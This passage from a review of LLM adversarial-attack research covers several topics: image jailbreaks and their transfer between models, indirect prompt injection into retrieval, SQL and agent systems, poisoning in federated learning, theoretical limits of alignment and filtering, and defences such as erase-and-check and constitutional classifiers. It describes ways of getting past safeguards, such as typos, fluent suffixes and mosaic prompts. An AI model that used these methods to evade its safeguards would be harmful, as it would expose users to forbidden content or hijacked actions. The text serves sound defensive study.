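where $E$ is the encoder and $x_{\text{harm}}$ is a picture of the forbidden subject. The result looks nothing like $x_{\text{harm}}$ to a person, but it lies almost on top of it in the embedding space, the space of the encoder's output. The language model receives only that output, so it cannot tell the two pictures apart. The search took 10 to 15 minutes on a graphics chip available through Google's online notebook service.

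*Jailbreak in Pieces* tested LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, another open model, with 6,400 queries across eight kinds of forbidden content. Three volunteers judged the answers without seeing the inputs. The best targets, which combined a picture with written words, succeeded in 87.0% of attempts on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Targets made with CLIP's text encoder succeeded less than 1% of the time, probably because CLIP places texts and images in different regions of its embedding space. These attempts serve as a control, showing that the vague questions and a distorted image were not enough by themselves. The averages are less reliable than the number of queries suggests, because each of the best rates comes from 800 attempts but only 16 different images. The lower rate on LLaMA-Adapter V2 doesn't prove that it is safer, because it is worse at interpreting images.

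A second experiment is closer to the case of Charlie's product page. The user makes an ordinary request, such as for help with a cover letter, while the conversation contains an attacker's altered image. The attacker's content appeared in 81% of LLaVA's answers and 42% of LLaMA-Adapter V2's. Direct hidden instructions, such as an order to reveal the system prompt, rarely worked.

This attack is grey-box by the survey's own definitions, since the attacker knows one component completely and the rest not at all, although Shayegani and colleagues call it black-box. It is the only attack in the survey's black-box section on images. The attack still worked after LLaVA's developers replaced its language model, Vicuna, with Llama 2, and the same risk applies to any product with a public, unchanged encoder. A company that trains or modifies its own encoder is not exposed in this way.

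### Do image attacks transfer between models?

An attacker without access to the target's encoder has to build the image on one model and hope that it works on another. The survey reports "significant levels of transferability" for the images made by Qi and colleagues, but their test measured toxic continuations, which are milder than a jailbreak. They gave three models 1,225 openings likely to lead to toxic text and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic continuations. Images made on one model raised the share of toxic continuations on another by between 8.7 and 23.3 percentage points. These figures are for the best of four images in each pairing, and the two largest increases were between models that both contained Vicuna.

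A few months after the survey, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They built images using three versions of MiniGPT-4, tested them on other models, and reported success rates of 59% on both mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA. They counted an answer as a success if it partly described a harmful image or only rephrased the request. If only direct harmful answers count, the rate falls to 25% on MiniGPT-v2 and 6% on InstructBLIP, but doesn't change on mPLUG-Owl2 or LLaVA.

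In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) then made the most thorough search for images that jailbreak multiple models, using more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimized on, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still did not transfer to others.

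Adversarial images transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started out identical and one was then trained on additional data, an image made on one raised the other's score for answers that were both harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score reached about 87.5% on the model used to make the image. An attacker with access to eight models closely related to the target could succeed nearly every time, but few attackers would have such models for a commercial product.

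Schaeffer and colleagues offered five possible reasons for their disagreement with Niu and colleagues. The most damaging is that Niu's team did not report how often the target models answered the same requests without an attack image. When Schaeffer's team removed the image from one published example of success on LLaVA, the model gave almost the same answer. LLaVA's reported rate was also close to what Schaeffer's team's own models scored with no attack.

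Other reasons to doubt the transfer results from Niu's team are weaker. One is the claim that the team started from images of weapons, which could prompt related answers, but their paper describes starting from plain grey. Another is the claim that they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but the paper says that irrelevant answers counted as failures. The 59% success rate on mPLUG-Owl2 may therefore reflect some real transfer, but how much is unknown without a baseline. The survey's general statement that image attacks transfer was too strong for jailbreaks.

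### A proposed explanation

Text jailbreaks do transfer, as Zou's suffix showed. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that whether an attack transfers depends on where it enters the model. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, but they may store the information internally in quite different ways. An attack on the shared input can therefore transfer, while an attack on one model's internal numbers usually cannot.

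The toy classifier illustrates this. Suppose a second classifier stores the two inputs in reverse order and reverses its weights to match. Both classifiers then give every input the same score, so changing the input to (0.1, 0.4) fools both. But suppose the attacker instead adds (−0.2, +0.2) directly to the stored numbers. The first classifier's score falls from 0.4 to −0.2, while the second's rises from 0.4 to 1.0. Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that if two models' internal representations differ by a random rotation, the harm that carries over from one model to the other averages zero, and large effects become very unlikely as the number of dimensions grows.

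They describe text as the shared input of a vision-language model and an image as more like a disturbance of the language model's internal state. They tested this by building text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and trying them on 14 others. The suffixes could clearly transfer, though some worked on every request to a new model and some on none. Image jailbreaks also transferred when the models' internal representations were closely aligned.

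The explanation also fits *Jailbreak in Pieces*. That attack imitates the encoder's output for a real picture, and any language model connected to that encoder has been trained to process such output. An image tuned through one particular language model has no such meaning shared across language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another cause, that an image can be changed in so many ways that the search finds a pattern specific to one model. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, therefore restrict the search. They randomly move, rotate and resize the pattern during the search, penalise fine pixel noise, and reward answers with the right meaning instead of exact words. They report strong transfer from a single open model, including to models from other families. This weakens the 2024 finding, but their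 commercial targets were small models such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3 Haiku, so the result does not show that the largest models are equally exposed.

### Newer models

Attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture transfer more easily between models than attacks that make it answer a forbidden request. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that altered images misled Claude 3.5 in 67% of cases and made it describe the attacker's chosen subject in 26%, compared with 52% and 7% for an earlier method. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of the same kind of attack on newer systems, in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe the attacker's subject instead of the original one. This might be enough for Charlie, who wants a shopping assistant to misjudge his product and doesn't need forbidden content.

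Newer models can still be harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested small commercial models by asking them whether an altered picture and caption matched. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time on both GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, but 33% of the time on GPT-5 nano and 47% on GPT-5 mini.

Jailbreaks that combine images and text remain a problem, and no single attack ranks models fairly. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested 15 models with a fixed set of these attacks. The most widely effective attack, MML, largely failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but both were particularly vulnerable to another attack, CSDJ. Testing them with MML alone would have missed this weakness.

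### Retrieved pages, databases and agents

Many products let a model fetch documents before it answers, and an attacker can hide instructions in those documents. This is called indirect prompt injection. Shayegani and colleagues describe two of its dangers, both identified by Greshake's team. An attacker can instruct the model to summarise a document wrongly, which matters most in medicine, finance and law, where people rely on the summary. An attacker can also instruct the model to ignore a particular source, and the user then gets an answer with no sign that anything is missing. The survey gives no success rates for either attack.

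The survey describes attacks on a chatbot connected to a database. The model turns a user's question into an SQL command, connecting software runs the command, and the model writes an answer from the results. In a study by Pedro and colleagues, an attacker could type a request that made the model write a command to delete a table. An attacker could also leave instructions in the database, to take effect when the model read them while answering someone else. According to the survey, such indirect attacks disrupted the service in 60% of attempts. The usual protection against SQL injection, keeping commands apart from user input, does not help here because the model writes the command.

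In another study in the survey, by Beckerich and colleagues, malicious software on a victim's computer uses a chatbot with web access to pass messages to and from the attacker's server. The computer appears to be communicating only with the chatbot, which makes the attacker harder to trace. This attack has no obvious place in the survey's five dimensions, because the attacker uses the model as a relay rather than harming it or getting a harmful answer from it.

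The database chatbot is a simple agent, meaning a system in which the model's output leads to actions. A sceptical reader may question a wrong summary, but the chatbot can delete a table before anyone reads its answer. The survey contains little about agents beyond such cases. Images can also trigger actions. Schaeffer and colleagues' review of earlier work includes a 2023 attack that used altered images to make LLaMA-Adapter misuse its tools.

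In the 2025 competition described in the previous section, about one in thirty attempts on newer agents succeeded. That is far below the 60% for the database chatbot, but the two figures come from different systems and attackers. An attacker who can keep trying also doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt independently had a one-in-thirty chance, 20 attempts would produce at least one success about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that works on one agent may fail on another. But someone who plants instructions on a popular web page gets a new attempt whenever an agent reads it, with no further work.

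### Corrupted updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker is one of the parties training the model. The survey describes an experiment by Han and colleagues with seven participants. In each round, one malicious participant submitted corrupted updates, and the shared model's test loss, a measure of its error on new data, rose to between 8 and 14 during training.

Han's team then added a defence called m-Krum, which scores each submitted model by its distance from the others, assuming that a corrupted model will differ from the rest. The server merged only the two models with the lowest scores. Over successive rounds, the loss fell towards the level it had without an attack.

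The defence keeps only two models out of seven, so it discards at least four honest ones, a drawback the survey does not discuss. A participant with unusual but valuable data, such as a hospital with rare cases, could be left out repeatedly because its model differs from the rest. The test also used random corruption, which is relatively easy to spot. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor would try to keep the harmful update close to the honest ones. The survey's table of defences obscures the kind of attack tested by describing it as "minor perturbations in input data", although the survey elsewhere describes the experiment as one in which a participant sabotages the training.

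## Why the attacks work, and the defences the survey reviews

Shayegani and colleagues list five reasons adversarial attacks work. The first comes from research on image classifiers by Ilyas and colleagues. A network learns any pattern that helps it predict the right answer, including patterns that people can't make sense of and that a small change to the input can destroy. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so one altered picture can fool several of them. This might help explain why nonsense suffixes work, but it doesn't explain role-play jailbreaks, which people understand as easily as the model does.

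The second cause is that training includes too few adversarial examples. This is close to mismatched generalization, the gap between a model's abilities and what its safety training covered. Attackers can keep inventing new kinds of adversarial examples, which limits the obvious remedy of adding more to the training data.

The third is that models and filters handle long texts badly. The survey's examples are product and film reviews, in which small changes are hard to spot, and these have little to do with jailbreaks. Later evidence is mixed. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap et al., 2026) tested five lightweight defences on ten small open models and found that long, reasoning-heavy prompts consistently got past them. Those prompts also escalated gradually and hid their purpose in a story, so length may not be why they worked. Shen and colleagues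 found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.156) between a jailbreak's length and its success.

The last two causes, imperfect alignment and the limits of filtering text by its meaning, each rest on a theoretical argument. The five causes do not include the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, which makes prompt injection possible.

### Prompting a rare behaviour back

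Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompt will bring it back. They treat a model as a blend of a well-behaved text generator and a badly behaved one, which starts with a small weight $\alpha$. They assume that the bad generator stays bad on average whatever the prompt, and that its text differs enough from the good generator's for each new sentence to give evidence about which one produced it. Under these assumptions, a prompt that resembles the bad generator's text shifts the blend towards that generator.

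Suppose the bad generator starts with odds of 1 to 999, and an attacker writes sentences that the bad generator is three times as likely to produce as the good one. By Bayes' rule, each sentence triples the odds. After seven sentences the odds are 2,187 to 999, which gives the bad generator 69% of the weight, and after ten it has 98%. If training had made the bad generator a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only six or seven more sentences to reach the same weight.

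To state the theorem exactly, Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The bad generator's average score is at most $\gamma$, a number below zero, after any prompt. They prove that for any small $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that this prompt needs no more than

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

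sentences, where $\beta$ measures how much evidence an average sentence gives. In the example, $\beta$ is log 3, or about 1.1. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the formula gives about ten sentences.

Shayegani and colleagues describe this theorem as a proof that some prompt will always produce undesirable content "with a probability of 1". That is too strong, because the theorem concerns an average score. The average can be −0.5 even if the model writes a very good sentence a quarter of the time. The survey also leaves out the theorem's assumptions, except that the model must keep a slight probability of behaving badly.

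Those assumptions are the weakest part of the argument. Any model can be described mathematically as a blend of two generators, but a real model need not contain a bad one with the required properties. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract one, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to make disagreeable statements and fed its text to the original. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. This supports the proposed mechanism, but producing a disagreeable sentence is much easier than producing several pages of correct instructions for a weapon.

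A limit on prompt length would have to be very tight to stop an attack that needs only a few sentences. A protective system prompt lengthens the attack in proportion to the system prompt's length, but in the experiment it delayed the change by only about one sentence. Generating several replies and keeping the best also helps little. In the example above, doing this with 100 replies adds about four sentences to the guaranteed length.

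A separate filter could help more, because the theorem covers only the model. The filter might block a prompt that changes the model's behaviour, especially if the prompt is obviously bad text. If a filter caught every harmful reply, the model's own tendencies would matter much less.

### Filtering text that the model can re-encode

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter on a model's output can catch every harmful reply. Their argument has three premises:

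1. The filter should judge text by its meaning. If a text is forbidden, any reversible encoding of it is also forbidden when the recipient can decode it.
2. The model can apply any reversible encoding that the user describes.
3. The filter has no way to find out which encodings the user can reverse.

Any harmless-looking reply could therefore be an encoded version of a forbidden text, so a filter that satisfies the first premise must block either every reply or none.

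The proof relies on an encoding chosen to fit the texts the filter permits, but a real user has to choose one without knowing what the filter permits or what the answer will be. For example, a codebook in which a cake recipe stands for a particular piece of ransomware is useless to someone who doesn't already have the ransomware. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers would have to use general rules, such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, and a filter can block gibberish if the developer is willing to block some legitimate data too.

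The second premise was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in long calculations. Connecting the model to a program that runs code largely removes that obstacle.

The third premise is easier to dispute. The user normally has to describe the encoding to the model, so a filter applied to both the question and the answer has access to that description. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the description might be a computer program, and that by Rice's theorem no general procedure can work out what every program will do. They concede that this result does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter can also refuse programs that it cannot analyse. The argument therefore rules out a perfect filter that never blocks anything harmless, but not one that stops most attacks.

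Their other attack, the mosaic prompt, is harder to defend against. A user asks for harmless pieces of a program in separate conversations and assembles them into ransomware. No single reply is forbidden, so even a perfect filter on each reply would not stop the attack. The user must know how the pieces fit together, which limits the attack to fairly skilled people. Glukhov and colleagues recommend the usual tools of computer security, such as controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

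### Six families of text defence

Shayegani and colleagues sort defences for text into hyperparameter tuning, auditing, filtering, human feedback, red teaming and adversarial training.

As an example of hyperparameter tuning, the survey cites Perez and Ribeiro's suggestion to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. This may make some prompt injections fail, but it also makes answers to legitimate prompts more random. The survey rightly calls it a weak defence.

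Auditing and red teaming are ways to find failures before users encounter them. Jones and colleagues' auditing program, ARCA, starts with an unwanted output and searches for a prompt that produces it. In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker. Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Neither method protects anyone until the developer fixes the failures it finds. Attackers can use the same searches, and Zou's team drew on ARCA in designing their suffix attack.

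Among defences based on human feedback, the survey recommends a method by Korbak and colleagues that teaches preferences during pretraining instead of afterwards. The model still learns from toxic text, but the training steers it away from writing such text itself. An automatic toxicity classifier can replace the human judges. If Wolf and colleagues are right, this kind of training helps only partly unless it removes the bad behaviour completely.

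Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data along with the correct responses. The survey's three examples cover swapped synonyms, altered characters and reordered words, which are mostly ways to make a classifier mislabel a text, and none deals with jailbreaks. According to the survey, nobody knew whether adversarial training could make a model immune to every attack.

Filters can check the prompt or the reply. Jain and colleagues reject prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. This catches many random-looking suffixes, which score high. Xu and colleagues instead delete words that raise the perplexity. AutoDAN gets past perplexity filters by writing fluent text. To check replies, Helbling and colleagues use a second LLM to judge whether the first one's answer is harmful, but encoded answers are again a problem.

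### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed an input filter with a mathematical guarantee. It uses an ordinary safety filter that labels a prompt safe or harmful. To defend against adversarial suffixes, it checks the whole prompt, then removes tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end one at a time, up to a chosen limit, and checks again after each removal. It rejects the prompt if the safety filter labels any version harmful.

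If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. A filter that recognises the plain request will therefore catch it with any suffix up to that length, including new ones. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covers 92% of 520 harmful prompts, because Llama 2 recognises that share without a suffix. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, recognised all 120 of its test prompts. With a limit of 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version wrongly rejected about 3% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%.

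Shayegani and colleagues write that accuracy tends to fall against longer attacks. This is true for safe prompts, because raising the limit on attack length adds checks, and each one could raise a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" looks more harmful without its last word. The guaranteed detection rate for harmful prompts does not fall as the limit rises.

The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. A suffix of up to 20 tokens needs 21 checks, one for the full prompt and 20 for the shortened versions. If the attacker can scatter up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt of 30, the procedure has to try every combination:

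$$1 + 30 + 435 + 4{,}060 = 4{,}526$$

With a limit of six scattered tokens, even the fast DistilBERT version averaged 28 seconds per prompt. For the suffix case, Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that checked only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but without the guarantee.

Erase-and-check defends well against short computed suffixes, but not against most handwritten jailbreaks. The jailbreaks Shen and colleagues collected from Reddit averaged 502 tokens, far above any limit Kumar's team tested. Erasing tokens also can't recover a plain request from one the attacker has encoded or reworded.

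### Ready-made safeguards

Shen and colleagues tested three existing safeguards on GPT-3.5. The survey reports that the safeguards reduced the average jailbreak success rate by only 3.2% (OpenAI's moderation service), 5.8% (OpenChatKit's moderation model) and 1.9% (Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails). These figures are percentage points and match the first version of Shen and colleagues' study. In the final version, the reductions are 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 points, respectively.

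The final version also reports effects larger than the average. OpenAI's service reduced the success rate of the most effective prompt from 99.4% to 56.3%. The service looks for categories such as violence and hate, while the test also included topics such as legal advice. Its average reduction was 19.2 points for physical harm and 14.8 for hate speech. The service was still far from reliable, but the survey's description of all three safeguards as "marginal" no longer fits it well.

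OpenAI's changes to GPT-3.5 itself had a bigger effect. The average success rate of the main groups of jailbreaks fell from 67.1% on the June 2023 version to 10.3% on the November version. The newer version refused even simple arithmetic when the question came inside a known jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspected a hidden safeguard. Adding typos to a tenth of the words was enough to get around it, raising the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

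### What the survey's defences leave out

The survey's summary table of defences has 12 rows. Eleven concern text, and the other is Han and colleagues' defence for federated learning. Only the suggestion to raise the model's temperature addresses prompt injection, although the survey covers prompt injection about as much as jailbreaks.

None of the rows concerns images. Shayegani and colleagues say they knew of no defences designed for multi-modal LLMs, and suggest borrowing from work on image classifiers. A developer could remove noise from pictures, train on altered ones, or combine the answers of several models. These were reasonable ideas in 2023, but the survey gives no evidence that they work against the attacks in its image chapter.

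### Tests against attackers who adapt

A defence can do well in tests only because the attacks were designed before it existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, therefore tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. They used automated methods that try a prompt, score the result and improve the next attempt, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none proved robust.

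Two of the defences try to stop prompt injection by changing the wording around untrusted text. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from an existing benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Other defences in the test train models on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which the survey's three examples of adversarial training did not cover. The results suggest that training on known attacks still doesn't reliably protect against new ones.

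Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much harder each defence made the attack. A defence that fails against a determined team may still stop someone who copies a prompt from a forum, but it should not be the only thing protecting a user's email account.

Defences also have side effects. Hong and colleagues tested nine, including a filter that blocks replies containing listed phrases. The filter greatly reduced harmful output but also damaged answers to ordinary questions. In some cases, adding a defence turned a safe reply into a harmful one. Another of the nine, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's gradients, lowered attack success by only 1.3 percentage points.

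### Filters that read the whole conversation

Filtering has advanced a good deal since the survey. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is forbidden and allowed. The training data also includes many harmless examples to limit false alarms. When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data. The input filter can catch attempts to get around the output filter, which would include a request to encode the answer.

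Two separate filters can still miss an exchange if the question and the answer each look harmless alone. The successor system, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing power, it runs its more computationally demanding classifiers only on content that an earlier check has flagged. Probes also check the model's internal activity for warning signs. Anthropic reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden questions, with few enough false alarms for use in products. It suggests using automated red teaming, an older method, to improve the training data further.

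The argument by Glukhov and colleagues is weaker if the filter checks the whole conversation, because the filter's input then includes an encoding that the user describes there. This does not stop a mosaic attack spread across several conversations. Stopping that attack requires monitoring over time.

These filters are also designed to stop jailbreaks, not prompt injection. Hong and colleagues point out that checking an agent's final reply can't undo its earlier actions. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do, for example by requiring the user's approval before it sends an email or deletes a database table.
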